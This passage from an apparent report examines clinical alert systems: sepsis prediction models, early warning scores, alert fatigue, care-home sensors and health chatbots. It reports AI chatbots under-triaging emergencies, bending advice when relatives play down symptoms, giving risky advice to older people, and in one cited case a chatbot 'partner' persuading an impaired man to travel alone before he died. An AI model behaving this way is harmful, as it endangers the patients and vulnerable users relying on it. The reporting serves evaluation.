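Many of the true alerts were also redundant. Only 183 patients in the study, about five per 1,000 stays, had sepsis, triggered an alert and had not received timely antibiotics. Staff would have had to look at roughly 38 patients with alerts to find one whose treatment an alert might have sped up.

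Epic had reported better results. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributed the gap to how Epic defined sepsis and its onset. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Singh did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, but a model trained this way predicts when clinicians will recognise sepsis, and they sometimes miss it.

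### How a model can learn the doctor's suspicion

The first version of the model also used antibiotics as an input. In old records, patients who receive antibiotics and blood cultures are much more likely to have sepsis, because doctors order these for people they suspect of having it. A model trained on such records gives weight to the orders, so on the ward its score may rise after the doctor has already acted. Anyone who looks only at the final diagnosis will count that alert as a success.

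Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how the model's accuracy depends on when it makes its predictions. They evaluated it three times on 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan, each time excluding more of its later predictions. Accuracy here is the chance that the model scores a patient with sepsis higher than one without, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

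| Predictions counted | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of these hospitalisations, so in the last row a patient with an alert was no more likely to have sepsis than one picked at random.

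In 85% of sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test (a blood test that can reveal poor circulation) before the patient met the formal criteria. Excluding predictions made after a blood culture order alone lowered accuracy to 0.53. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, suspected that some of the data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion", according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*.

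Copying explains only part of the Epic model's fall in accuracy, because any model has less data early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple model that did not use clinicians' orders as inputs. Its accuracy fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, compared with a fall of 0.15 for the Epic model, so more than half of the Epic model's fall may reflect the difficulty of predicting early.

Accuracy was still just 0.55 in a less strict evaluation, where the researchers ignored tests and cut off predictions only at the first order for antibiotics or fluids. The strictest evaluation may be too strict because a lactate test was the first sign of treatment in 47% of sepsis cases, and a doctor may order one without having settled on sepsis. An alert at that point might still bring the antibiotics forward.

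The Houston results are similar. Ostermayer and colleagues examined 145,885 emergency visits in 2023 and found that half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after its onset, with a median lead time of zero minutes. About 31% of patients with an alert had sepsis at some point in their stay, but fewer than 8% developed it within six hours after the alert, so the positive predictive value depended heavily on the time window the researchers used.

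*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports outside estimates of the first version's accuracy from 0.47 to 0.83. Some of that range must come from differences between hospitals, but Kamran and colleagues produced almost the same range at one hospital just by changing which predictions they counted.

### The second version

In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis model that each hospital can tune on its own records. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 visits and stays at four health systems between 2023 and 2025, with the old version running silently beside it. They set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

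The new version did better at every site. Its accuracy before onset ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version, and its positive predictive value ranged from 13% to 26%, compared with 7% to 14%. It also largely passed the test that the old version had failed, with accuracy still at 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or cultures. Among the patients it caught, the median warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that order, depending on the site. At the Oregon site, though, a quarter of these warnings gave staff almost no head start.

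False alerts remain the main problem. At Michigan, the results imply about 25 true alerts, 16 missed cases and 163 false alerts per 1,000 patients. The new version seems to find a larger share of cases than the older study there reported, without reducing the number of false alarms, but the comparison is rough because the studies used different patients and definitions of sepsis. When Wong and colleagues counted every score above the threshold, including repeats for the same patient, they found that staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. Silencing repeats for eight hours would cut the volume considerably but would not make the remaining alerts more accurate.

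The test was somewhat circular. The new alerts were live, so they could prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the definition of sepsis. That would make the model look more accurate than it was. The recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the new version arrived, which suggests the effect was small. The study did not examine whether fewer patients died.

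The findings about the original version also matter to patients today. According to Epic, more than 100 health care organisations still used it in August 2025, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version.

### Six warning scores compared

Other scores warn of deterioration in general. In *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024) compared six of them on 362,926 stays at seven hospital sites in the Yale New Haven system. Deterioration meant that a patient on an ordinary ward died or moved to intensive care. Three of the scores use AI: eCART, the Epic Deterioration Index and the Rothman Index. The National Early Warning Score (NEWS), its successor NEWS2 and the Modified Early Warning Score just add up points for abnormal vital signs, which a nurse can do on paper.

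The table shows each score's results at a high-risk threshold, which the researchers set so that all the scores had similar rates of false alarms.

| Score | Stays with an alert | Deteriorations caught | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| eCART (AI) | 12.9% | 76.1% | 11 hours |
| NEWS | 14.2% | 67.3% | 8 hours |
| NEWS2 | 13.9% | 65.4% | 6 hours |
| Modified Early Warning Score | 16.7% | 64.9% | 5 hours |
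| Epic Deterioration Index (AI) | 10.5% | 53.7% | 1 hour |
| Rothman Index (AI) | 8.0% | 47.5% | 0 hours |

The best score used AI, but NEWS beat the other two AI scores, so whether a score uses AI is a poor guide for a hospital choosing between them. The paper lists AgileMD, which sells eCART, among its affiliations, so an independent repeat would be useful. The researchers also calculated eCART and the paper scores afterwards from the records, whereas the other two AI scores ran during care, when clinicians could see them and perhaps prevent some of the deteriorations.

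When calculating median warning times, Edelson and colleagues counted every deterioration a score missed as zero hours of warning. The Rothman Index missed more than half of the deteriorations, so its median was zero, however early its successful alerts came. The Epic index missed 46%, so its one-hour median is among the shortest warnings it gave. The medians fairly summarize what a patient could expect from each score, but they don't distinguish late alerts from alerts that never came.

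The researchers cite evidence that patients may do better if they reach intensive care within four to six hours of meeting the criteria for deterioration. Eleven hours' warning would leave time for that, but one hour probably would not. However, the study could not show how many of these patients the staff were already worried about, so it remains unclear whether even the best score identifies deterioration that staff have not already recognized.

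A hospital can get earlier warnings by lowering the alert threshold, but this also produces more alerts. With NEWS, using a threshold of 5 instead of 7 raised the median warning time from 8 hours to 31 and the share of deteriorations caught from 67% to 84%. It also raised the share of stays with an alert from 14% to 32%. Staff who complain about false alarms and staff who complain about late alerts may therefore be asking for opposite changes to the same setting.

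### How many alerts staff answer

More alerts help only if people still respond to them. In the first ten months of 2023, the Epic sepsis alert fired more than 140,000 times across the Yale system, and staff acknowledged 13% of the alerts, according to AgileMD's *Sepsis Alliance Webinar Recap*. AgileMD sells a competing product, so it had an incentive to pick an unflattering figure, but 13% is within the range for other systems, where staff have typically responded to between 6% and 45% of alerts.

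The burden can also rise suddenly. EHRIntelligence reported that Michigan switched off its sepsis alerts in April 2020, a few weeks into the COVID-19 pandemic, after nurses complained of too many. A study of 24 hospitals found that the share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21% around the time the first COVID-19 cases arrived. The patients had changed while the software stayed the same, much as in model drift.

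Staff who have stopped reading alerts will also miss anything attached to them. In a randomised trial reported in *Lessons learned from sepsis microlearning intervention*, researchers put a short lesson on sepsis inside an alert for nurses. The alert fired over 30,000 times, but nurses opened the lesson 30 times, and patients did not get antibiotics any sooner.

An override is a decision to reject an alert, while an unacknowledged alert may never have been read. The two look similar in a log but need different remedies. A high override rate also does not prove fatigue. If alerts have a positive predictive value of 12%, a clinician who judged every alert correctly would reject 88% of them. Fatigue causes harm when staff also reject true alerts, so a hospital needs to measure response rates separately for true and false alerts.

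Suppose staff at a hospital with Michigan's figures responded to 13% of alerts without being able to tell which were true. They would respond to about three of the 22 true alerts per 1,000 stays, and to fewer than one of the five for patients still waiting for antibiotics. In practice, staff can often tell, at least partly, from the patient's condition, so they would probably miss fewer. But alerts add little if staff need to know already which patients are ill to benefit from them.

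### Alerts that helped

Some alerts seem to have saved lives. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a meta-analysis, combined 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death where emergency departments used sepsis alerts (95% confidence interval 9% to 29%). This is an association across very different systems, and hospitals that install alerts often improve their sepsis care in other ways at the same time. A randomised trial in Thailand gives firmer evidence that alerts speed up treatment. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reports that in the trial, with machine-learning alerts, 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% under standard care.

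TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System from Johns Hopkins University and the company Bayesian Health, ran at five American hospitals for two years. Clinicians assessed 89% of its 31,591 alerts, 53% of them within an hour and 73% within three, according to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*. The system caught 82% of sepsis cases, and clinicians confirmed 38% of the alerts they assessed.

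The designers of TREWS accepted somewhat later alerts to make them more credible. At clinicians' request, the version at one of the hospitals did not alert until the patient showed some sign of organ dysfunction. The system also told users which factors had triggered the alert. In Smith's *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts*, Kathleen Blake of the American Medical Association reports the researchers' guess that this is why clinicians adopted it. Some experts want a positive predictive value of about 60% before an alert interrupts anyone. Experience with TREWS suggests that clinicians will accept a considerably lower value if they can see the reasons for an alert.

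Patients whose clinicians confirmed the alert within three hours got their first antibiotic order nearly two hours sooner than the others. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted within three hours. But patients were not randomly assigned to a fast or slow response. Doctors may confirm an alert quickly when the sepsis is obvious, and obvious sepsis gets prompt antibiotics anyway. The researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were and how their illness presented, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The comparison is better evidence for responding to alerts promptly than for having alerts at all.

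Kaiser Permanente, a large American health care provider, uses software called the Advance Alert Monitor to estimate each ward patient's risk of death or unplanned transfer to intensive care over the next 12 hours. The software sends an alert when that risk reaches 8%. Ward staff never see the score. A specially trained nurse working remotely reviews the record and, where necessary, calls a rapid-response nurse at the hospital, who has no other patients. That nurse assesses the patient and contacts the doctor. The model produces about one new alert a day for every 35 patients, few enough for someone to look at each one properly.

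*Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar et al., 2020) compared 15,487 hospitalisations that reached the alert threshold after an alert programme started with 28,462 earlier ones that would have triggered an alert. The 19 hospitals started the programme at different times, which helped to separate its effect from general trends. After adjustment, the risk of death within 30 days was 16% lower with the programme (95% confidence interval 10% to 22%). The estimated difference was 3.8 percentage points, or one fewer death for about every 26 patients who reached the threshold.

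The researchers could not say how this happened. They found no clear change in treatments or in how often staff measured vital signs, and they could not rule out a broad improvement in hospital culture. A better culture would presumably also have helped ward patients who never reached the threshold, but their mortality hardly changed. However, these patients were much less ill and had less to gain.

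The model caught only 49% of deteriorations, so accuracy alone is unlikely to explain the programme's success. Another hospital tried an automated version of NEWS, the score that came second in the Yale comparison, and saw no change in deaths or intensive care admissions. Escobar and colleagues note that frontline nurses there largely ignored the score. Kaiser, by contrast, paid people to answer the alerts and could spread the cost over 21 hospitals, which most health systems can't do.

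Stroke alerts are easier to get right than alerts that predict who will fall ill. The software looks for a blocked artery on a scan the patient has already had, then notifies an on-call specialist team that knows to remove the clot. *Augmentation or erosion?* includes a randomised trial of such alerts at four stroke centres, where they cut the time to treatment by about 11 minutes. That gain is modest, but it matters because brain tissue dies quickly without blood.

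### Health chatbots and emergencies

People at home increasingly describe their symptoms to an LLM, and in an emergency the alert they need is advice to go to hospital now. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, its health adviser for consumers, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) tested it on 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 variations, which gave 960 answers. Triage means sorting patients by urgency, and under-triage means advising care that is not urgent enough.

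ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of the emergencies. It recognised classic emergencies such as stroke and anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), but it told patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, and patients whose breathing was about to fail, to be assessed within 24 to 48 hours. Most of the doctors who reviewed drafted replies missed ketoacidosis too. The condition may be hard for both people and software to recognise, because its early symptoms resemble those of milder illnesses.

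In borderline cases, the odds that the recommendation would change were also almost 12 times higher when the case mentioned a relative or friend who played down the symptoms, although the confidence interval, from 3.7 to 36.6, leaves the size of this effect very uncertain. Most of the changes were towards less urgent care. This is still worrying for older people, whose families often describe their symptoms for them. Messages directing suicidal users to crisis support were unpredictable too, and appeared more often when the user had named no specific method than when they had named one.

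The researchers picked the cases to stress the system, so the 52% is not the chance that a typical user gets dangerous advice. The 16 variations of a case are also not separate emergencies. The test had no comparison group of people deciding without the chatbot, some of whom would also have stayed at home.

*Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review from October 2026, gives much lower figures for AI triage tools, with under-triage in 2% to 17% of assessments and over-triage in 8% to 29%. No study in the review attributed serious harm to the tool. These rates mostly cover all users, few of whom have an emergency. If one user in ten had an emergency and a tool under-triaged 52% of those, it would under-triage only about 5% of all users, which is within the review's range. A tool can therefore have a low overall rate and still often under-triage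 the patients who most need urgent care.

People may also ignore correct advice. In one of the reviewed studies, 53% of the patients whom the tool classed as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours. Some presumably did not need to, but a chatbot has no rapid-response nurse to check which patients needed emergency care.

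## Monitoring and assistance in care homes and older people's homes

Kaiser Permanente employs specialist nurses to answer its alerts, but a care home may have no nurse in the building at night. *Implementing monitoring technologies in care homes for people with dementia* (Hall, Brown Wilson and colleagues, 2017) studied three English homes in 2014. The smallest had 27 beds, employed no nurses and had at least two care workers at night. The other two each had 60 beds, with one registered nurse and five or six care workers at night.

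If a resident of the smallest home falls and both workers have to help her up, nobody is free to answer the next alarm. If she may have broken a hip, the workers, who have much less clinical training than a hospital nurse, have to call an outside nurse, doctor or ambulance and describe her condition.

Staff in all three homes learned to use the bed monitors mostly through informal introductions from senior colleagues. At one of the larger homes, staff disagreed about which residents had a bed sensor. A care worker who wrongly thinks a resident has one may take the lack of an alarm as a sign that the resident is safe, and so make an omission error.

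Many care home residents, unlike the London patient with the false diabetes diagnosis, have dementia and may not remember a fall or be able to say that an alarm failed. Only three of the nine residents whom Hall and colleagues recruited could hold a conversation about the technology.

### What the sensors measure

Each sensor measures something simple, such as pressure, heat or sound, and software infers from it that someone has left the bed or fallen. *Ethics of Sensor-Based Surveillance of People with Dementia in Clinical Practice* (Lahr, Schulze and colleagues, 2025) describes the main types that residents do not have to wear. The table adds other common devices. Some of the gaps in detection follow from what each device measures.

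| Sensor | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Under-mattress sensor | Pressure and movement in bed | Anything that happens after the person gets up |
| Floor mat | Weight beside the bed | A person who gets out on the other side |
| Infrared camera | Body heat, as an image | A person behind furniture or out of view |
| Radar or lidar | Position and movement, from reflected radio waves or laser light | A person behind an obstacle or out of range |
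| Microphone | Calls for help and unusual sounds | A silent fall |
| Wearable tag | Movement or location | A person who has taken it off |
| Door, fridge and plug sensors | Activity around the home | Who is there and why |

Monitoring systems that work well in the laboratory may not work well in care homes. Lahr and colleagues cite laboratory studies in which radar detected falls reliably with few false alarms, but in nursing homes its false-alarm rate was above 50%. An under-mattress bed-exit alarm on a geriatric ward had a rate of 32%. If these rates are shares of all alarms, they are far better than the rate for the sepsis alerts, which had a positive predictive value of 12%. But at night a false alarm may take one of only two workers away from another resident.

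A bed-exit alarm also leaves little time to respond. If an unsteady resident falls 30 seconds after sitting up and the care worker needs two minutes to reach her, help will arrive after the fall. Setting the alarm to sound when she moves to the edge of the bed gains some time, but then it will also go off when she only wants a drink of water.

### Replacing the night round

On a traditional night round, staff look in on every resident at fixed times. Freeman, Otalvaro Zapata and Sargent (2025), in *Enhancing Quality of Resident Care and Staff Efficiency Through Implementation of Sensors*, studied three care homes in western Canada that put a sensor called Toch Sleepsense under residents' beds. It showed staff who was in bed and their heart and breathing rates. A nurse at one home said the hourly checks it replaced had involved opening the door, listening for breathing and sometimes shaking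 residents to make sure they were all right. With the sensor, staff could keep a laptop open while they folded laundry, and respond when someone got up.

Residents can sleep undisturbed when monitoring replaces hourly night rounds. On these rounds, staff open each resident's door eight or nine times a night and usually find nothing wrong. Freeman and colleagues link poor sleep in care homes to falls, agitation and faster cognitive decline, so no longer waking residents may prevent some of the harm the rounds are meant to detect.

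Nurses on a 20-bed geriatric hospital ward in Freiburg, Germany, saw similar benefits. Walzer, Schön and colleagues (2025), in *Experiences With an In-Bed Real-Time Motion Monitoring System on a Geriatric Ward*, followed the ward for 18 weeks after it installed under-mattress sensors that could alert nurses when a patient moved to the edge of the bed or left it. One nurse said the alerts meant "you don't have to permanently do visual controls". Another said staff used to wake patients every two or three hours to turn them to prevent pressure sores, but could now let a patient sleep if the monitor showed enough movement.

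Nine of the ten nurses who completed a survey wanted to keep using the system. But 21 were eligible, and those who liked it may have been more willing to take part. The system's two uses also carry different risks, because a bed-exit alert prompts a nurse to go to the patient, while she may skip a visit because of what she sees on the movement display. If the monitor registers a patient's restless arms as sufficient movement, the skin over his hip may stay under pressure all night.

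Once the round has gone, an omission error can last until morning. Suppose falls are equally likely at any time between 22:00 and 07:00, and a resident who falls cannot get up. With hourly rounds, she waits half an hour on average. Now suppose the home replaces the rounds with a sensor that detects 90% of falls, and staff arrive five minutes after each alarm. If the sensor misses her fall, she waits for the morning shift, which takes four and a half hours on average. The average wait for all falls is then:

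0.9 × 5 minutes + 0.1 × 270 minutes = 31.5 minutes

The average wait for help has hardly changed. Nine in ten residents now get help almost at once, but the other one may lie on the floor for up to nine hours. Two rounds a night would shorten the longest waits considerably.

| Arrangement | Average wait | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly rounds, no sensor | 30 minutes | 1 hour |
| Sensor, no rounds | 32 minutes | 9 hours |
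| Sensor, with rounds at 01:00 and 04:00 | 14 minutes | 3 hours |

These figures assume that staff answer every alarm. If they miss one true alarm in five, the average wait rises to 79 minutes with the sensor alone and to 29 minutes with the two rounds.

In real homes, a sensor may also fail repeatedly for the same people. Staff in the Canadian homes reported inaccurate readings for one very light resident and for two residents who shared a bed. The system may never protect residents like these, even if it works well for everyone else. Staff on rounds can also notice things a bed sensor does not report, such as a wet sheet or a resident who is in pain but lying still. The Freiburg nurses often combined their checks with other tasks, which may be why they disagreed about whether the sensors saved them any walking.

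### What happens to the time saved

Väisänen, Karhulahti-Nordström and colleagues (2026), in *Can Technology Use Alleviate Workforce Needs in Finnish Assisted Living Services?*, compared 34 units that used night-time monitoring with 18 that did not. All provided round-the-clock care, and none of the systems used AI. For a week in spring 2024, staff recorded how they spent their shifts. After adjustment for differences between units, workers in units with monitoring spent 45 more minutes per night shift on direct care (95% confidence interval 10 to 81). But these units also had about half a worker fewer at night for a unit with 24 residents.

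Residents can get less direct care overall even when each worker provides more, if there are fewer workers. Before adjustment, the figures correspond to about one and a half workers for 24 residents without monitoring, and one with it. Suppose each worker without monitoring spends three hours a night on direct care, for a total of 4.5 hours. One worker with monitoring would provide 3.75 hours, which is 45 minutes less. At these staffing levels, residents get more direct care overall only if each worker without monitoring spends less than an hour and a half a night on it.

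Lower staffing may explain part of the 45 minutes, since each worker has more residents to look after. Väisänen and colleagues adjusted for each unit's general staffing level, but apparently not for the number of people on duty at night. Residents in the units with monitoring also had somewhat lower care needs, so those units might have employed fewer night staff even without monitoring.

Finnish legislation now encourages care units to replace staff with technology. Units that use technology that could replace care work may reduce their staffing by up to 0.04 workers per resident, to a minimum of 0.60. For 24 residents, that is nearly one full-time worker. The reduction is reasonable if the technology saves that much work, but it also leaves fewer people to answer alarms or return to regular rounds when the system fails.

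The same units faced a similar trade-off with medicines. Many received residents' tablets from a pharmacy in machine-packed bags, one for each dose. Staff in units with dispensing technology spent about ten minutes less per shift on medicines, but some said they were losing the ability to identify tablets. A worker who can no longer identify tablets can check the name on the bag but may not notice a wrong tablet inside.

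### Alarms that come late or go unanswered

At one of the Canadian homes, the sensors sent updates every minute and overloaded the Wi-Fi, which delayed alerts. Cleaners dislodged sensors when they moved beds. Only 54% of the staff surveyed said they trusted the notifications, even though 76% of them came from the home where the introduction had gone well. In Finland, 101 care workers answered an open question about night-time monitoring. Some said residents slept much more calmly, but others complained that alarms came late and that devices reacted to the slightest movement.

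Staff may not respond to alerts even when they arrive on time. Hall and colleagues found that some staff seemed to avoid carrying pagers by leaving them without batteries or claiming they were broken. The systems sent every alarm to the whole building, so staff heard many alarms for residents assigned to other workers. The researchers often saw staff apparently ignore alarms. Staff later explained that they knew which residents tended to set off alarms and where those residents were.

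Ignoring an alarm can be calibrated reliance. A care worker who can see a resident in the lounge has no reason to run to her empty bedroom. The same habit is more dangerous at night, because the resident whose alarm sounds most often may also get up most often, and so have the most chances to fall.

When staff find a resident on the floor in the morning, an investigator has to establish whether the sensor detected the fall, when the alert reached someone and what that person did. A better sensor will not help if the alert went to a pager with no battery, and retraining staff will not help if the Wi-Fi delayed the alert by 20 minutes.

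Managers at the 27-bed home also put sensors on the bedroom doors to make sure night staff did their rounds, at first without telling them. A worker can open a door without looking at the resident, so the system could record a check that nobody had properly made, as the hospital computers did when they accepted barcodes stuck to doorjambs.

### How care workers reshape the system

*Caregivers’ Phase-Specific Roles in Integrating Digital Technologies in Chinese Nursing Homes* (Chang and Wang, 2026) describes six months of fieldwork at two homes, including interviews with 30 caregivers. Both homes were introducing a system that combined motion sensors, pressure mats, wearable trackers, bed-exit alarms and microphones, and used AI to distinguish routine activity from possible emergencies.

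Caregivers constantly adjusted the monitoring system. One lengthened the interval between motion alerts from 15 to 30 minutes during breakfast and bathing, because staff were already with the residents. Another spent two nights adjusting the mats of a resident with Parkinson's disease, whose tremors kept setting off false alarms, and expected to have to readjust them if the resident's medication changed. For residents who wandered at night, caregivers often suspended the bed-exit alarm and checked on them in person.

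They also kept some of their old routines. During the unreliable early weeks, a junior caregiver and a colleague had divided room checks and written records between them. They kept doing this after two weeks of stable operation because, as the caregiver put it, "we couldn't just trust it". Their caution was the opposite of complacency, but it meant the system had not yet saved them those checks.

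All these caregivers departed from the system's standard settings or intended use, but the risks differ. Someone who suspends an alarm and makes direct checks replaces one safeguard with another. Lowering a sensor's sensitivity reduces false alarms but may also hide real falls, and adds no other safeguard to catch them. Chang and Wang did not measure how many falls the adjusted sensors missed.

Colleagues also need to know about the changes. Staff recorded problems and fixes in a shared spreadsheet. The day shift put preventing falls first and the night shift wanted to protect sleep, and after weeks of argument they agreed on different settings for each shift. But staff rarely made a formal record when they switched off an alert for a resident's sake. One caregiver turned off a voice-activated alert because it made a resident uneasy, and worried that someone would notice. A colleague on the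 next shift might then rely on an alert that was no longer working, so even a change made out of kindness can start workflow drift.

One experienced caregiver heard claims that the system gave no false alarms, so she tested its fall detection by dropping a weighted pillow from different heights. The test was easy to run and used the equipment in the building where people would depend on it, although a pillow does not fall like a frail person sliding off a mattress.

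Few other homes may be able to do as much. These two were national demonstration sites with engineers available to modify the system, and their managers said they required caregivers to have college degrees. A home with two workers on duty could hardly spare one for two nights to adjust a single resident's mat.

### Whether fewer residents fall

The evidence that sensors prevent falls is weak. Freeman and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Shorr and colleagues, which found no significant difference in falls between hospital units with and without bed alarms. Väisänen and colleagues mention that some research on sensors for older people found moderate reductions in falls. Lahr and colleagues cite preliminary conference results in which falls dropped by half, but they also warn that existing studies of room and bed sensors lack patient outcomes or include too few falls to be informative.

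These studies do not show what will happen if a care home replaces its rounds with monitoring. The hospital trial tested whether bed alarms reduced falls, and a home that also stops checking its residents makes a much larger change. The studies in Freiburg and Canada did not measure falls. When one Freiburg nurse suggested that removing the system might lead to a fall or two, a colleague replied that the system could not have prevented those falls either.

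Lahr and colleagues nevertheless recommend discreet sensors as standard care for people with dementia who are at high risk of falling. A stronger argument for sensors may be that they help staff find people sooner. Lahr and colleagues cite a study in which staff responded immediately when sensors detected a fall, while patients without sensors waited longer. A nurse in Canada recalled a resident who used to slide across the floor to the door to call for help when he forgot his call bell.

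A home that counts only falls could therefore miss the main benefit. The number of recorded falls might rise after it installs sensors, because staff would also learn of residents who fell and got up before anyone noticed. The home should also record how long residents lie on the floor after a fall and how often they are injured.

Sensor data can also influence treatment. One Canadian manager described using a resident's sleep score to argue to a doctor that the prescribed risperidone, an antipsychotic, was not enough. The manager valued the score because it made the nurses' concerns seem objective. But the homes' sensors had given inaccurate readings, and antipsychotics can make falls more likely, so the doctor would need to know why the resident was awake before changing the dose.

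### Who answers an alert in a private home

In a private home, there may be nobody on duty. *Adopting and embedding home sensors in social care* (2025) examines three English councils, identified by pseudonyms. The researchers interviewed 51 staff and other professionals, 16 relatives or informal carers, and three people who had sensors in their homes.

In all three areas, the response depended heavily on families. In Riverbourne, a monitoring team reviewed the data and contacted relatives, who had to visit or find someone else to go. Eastvale's supplier dealt with urgent alerts, such as those for falls, but relatives had to watch for gradual changes in activity. Steelgate's pilot sensors sent no urgent alerts because they could not connect to the city's emergency response system. The council offered participants separate, optional emergency equipment.

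Relatives often found the sensors reassuring, and some could stop making routine phone calls. But one son, who checked his mother's data every night before bed, said, "I can breathe easy, until I look at the app again." The arrangement may also fail if a relative falls ill or can no longer cope. An Eastvale practitioner feared that families would be unable to keep their commitments.

Even Riverbourne's specialist team was unsure who was responsible for acting on the data. A council employee said short-term monitoring after a hospital stay needs someone to look at the data regularly, and that this "isn't really in place".

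Relatives might easily mistake a sensor's dead battery for a quiet day. Riverbourne's team could not check battery levels remotely, so it visited homes every six months to maintain the sensors, but a battery could die between visits. Eastvale's installers could see when a sensor went offline, and contacted the family or visited to repair it. Some people also unplugged the equipment themselves, and weak internet connections in some rural homes forced the council to withdraw its offer.

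Sensor data can be misleading even when the sensors work. One family said social care staff gave the data more weight than the family's own concerns about a grandmother's wandering. This would be automation bias if the family was right, but the evaluation gives only the family's account. Another relative treated her mother's afternoon outing as an emergency because, although it looked normal, it was very unusual for her mother in the circumstances. She knew her mother's habits and reasons, which a monitoring service could not see in the data.

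Council staff also used sensors to check what care companies told them. One company asked for a larger care package, saying that a client regularly stayed up until two in the morning, but the data showed the client in bed from eleven until morning. The data were useful for checking that claim, although a bed sensor cannot show how much help someone needed to get to bed.

*New and emerging technology for adult social care* (Glasby, Litchfield and colleagues, 2022), an earlier evaluation of an AI sensor system at three English sites, found more basic problems. The system was supposed to notice, for example, that someone who usually drank five cups of tea by a certain hour had drunk only one, but participants found the sensors too unstable to collect reliable data for long enough. By 2025, people interviewed in the three councils generally considered their systems reliable if someone maintained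 them and the connection worked. But the researchers could not obtain the data needed to judge whether the benefits justified the cost.

### Whether residents can object

A patient in Freiburg called the sensor a spy because it alerted the nurses when the patient tried to go to the toilet alone. The nurses thought the alert had worked, because they arrived in time to help someone who was unsteady. They treated complaints about being watched as exceptions, and Walzer and colleagues found no sign that the nurses had explored these complaints further. Lahr and colleagues argue that staff should respond to such an alarm by helping people do what they got up to do, instead of making them return to bed.

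They also hold that staff should switch off a sensor if a patient who is capable of deciding refuses it. In one of the homes that Hall and colleagues studied, a resident kept refusing a pressure mat even though she had hurt herself falling out of bed, and the managers accepted her choice for as long as she was able to decide. When a person can no longer decide, staff and relatives have to judge what that person would have wanted.

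This is difficult when someone objects without explaining why. A resident in one of the Chinese homes covered a sensor with a scarf and insisted that her bedroom was private. A caregiver moved the sensor to a corner of the ceiling and made it less conspicuous. That probably made the room more comfortable, but the resident may have been objecting to the monitoring itself, which continued.

Another resident, who had dementia, thought a blinking light meant the motion sensor was broken and tried to unplug it. A caregiver put frosted tape over the light, and the resident stopped noticing the device. The resident was mistaken, but staff who get used to dismissing residents' concerns about devices may also dismiss a correct one.

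Families face similar choices. One family in Riverbourne told a woman with dementia that the sensors were property alarms, because they thought the real explanation would confuse her. In Steelgate, a relative who added cameras to a woman's home said the woman "would be mortified" to know about them. The family had told her, but the relative doubted that she understood.

### Chatbots for older people and their carers

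Older people also use chatbots for advice and company. Fan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *GRANDGUARD*, cite a 2025 poll in which 55% of Americans over 50 said they had used AI chatbots or voice assistants. The researchers tested ten LLMs on 500 requests that would be risky for an older person. One example is asking how to repair a ceiling light alone in the dark. They counted an answer as safe only if it acknowledged the age-related risk and did not encourage the dangerous action.

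By this standard, the share of unsafe answers ranged from 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77% for GPT-4.1 mini. The standard is strict, because a cautious answer failed if it did not mention the user's age or frailty. Only 3% to 28% of answers failed both requirements. The researchers selected the requests for risk, and LLMs wrote most of them, so the figures do not describe ordinary conversations. Developers have since released newer models. When asked directly, most of the tested models recognised at least 60% of the requests as unsafe, so they often gave bad advice about dangers they could identify.

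Neither requirement tests whether a chatbot hands the user over to a person. An answer could pass by telling an older woman to wait for help before she climbs a ladder, even if she has nobody to ask. Fan and colleagues cite the 2025 death of a cognitively impaired 76-year-old man after a chatbot "partner" persuaded him to travel alone. They also reviewed 25 documented cases of AI-related harm to older people, including financial exploitation through chatbots and medical emergencies after AI health advice. The cases show that such harm happens but not how often.

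When a family carer asks on someone else's behalf, playing down the symptoms can make the advice less urgent, as it did in the test of ChatGPT Health.

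## How organisations turn a recommendation into the decision

An organisation can turn a tool's advice into the decision in practice, even if its policy still describes the tool as advisory. It chooses what appears on the screen, what doctors and nurses must write when they disagree with the software, which figures managers watch and how many patients staff see. These choices leave doctors and nurses less free to ignore the advice than a daughter who asks a chatbot about her mother's symptoms, who can ignore the answer without penalty.

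### From advice to default

The software's answer often becomes the default, so it takes effect unless somebody steps in. Defaults strongly affect prescribing. In 2016, Mitesh Patel and colleagues reported that generics rose from 75% to 98% of prescriptions after a Pennsylvania health system changed its ordering software so that doctors prescribed the generic drug unless they ticked a box. Doctors were as free as before to choose a brand. That default favoured cheaper drugs and was mostly harmless, but when software suggests a wrong dose, the same inertia can let it reach the patient.

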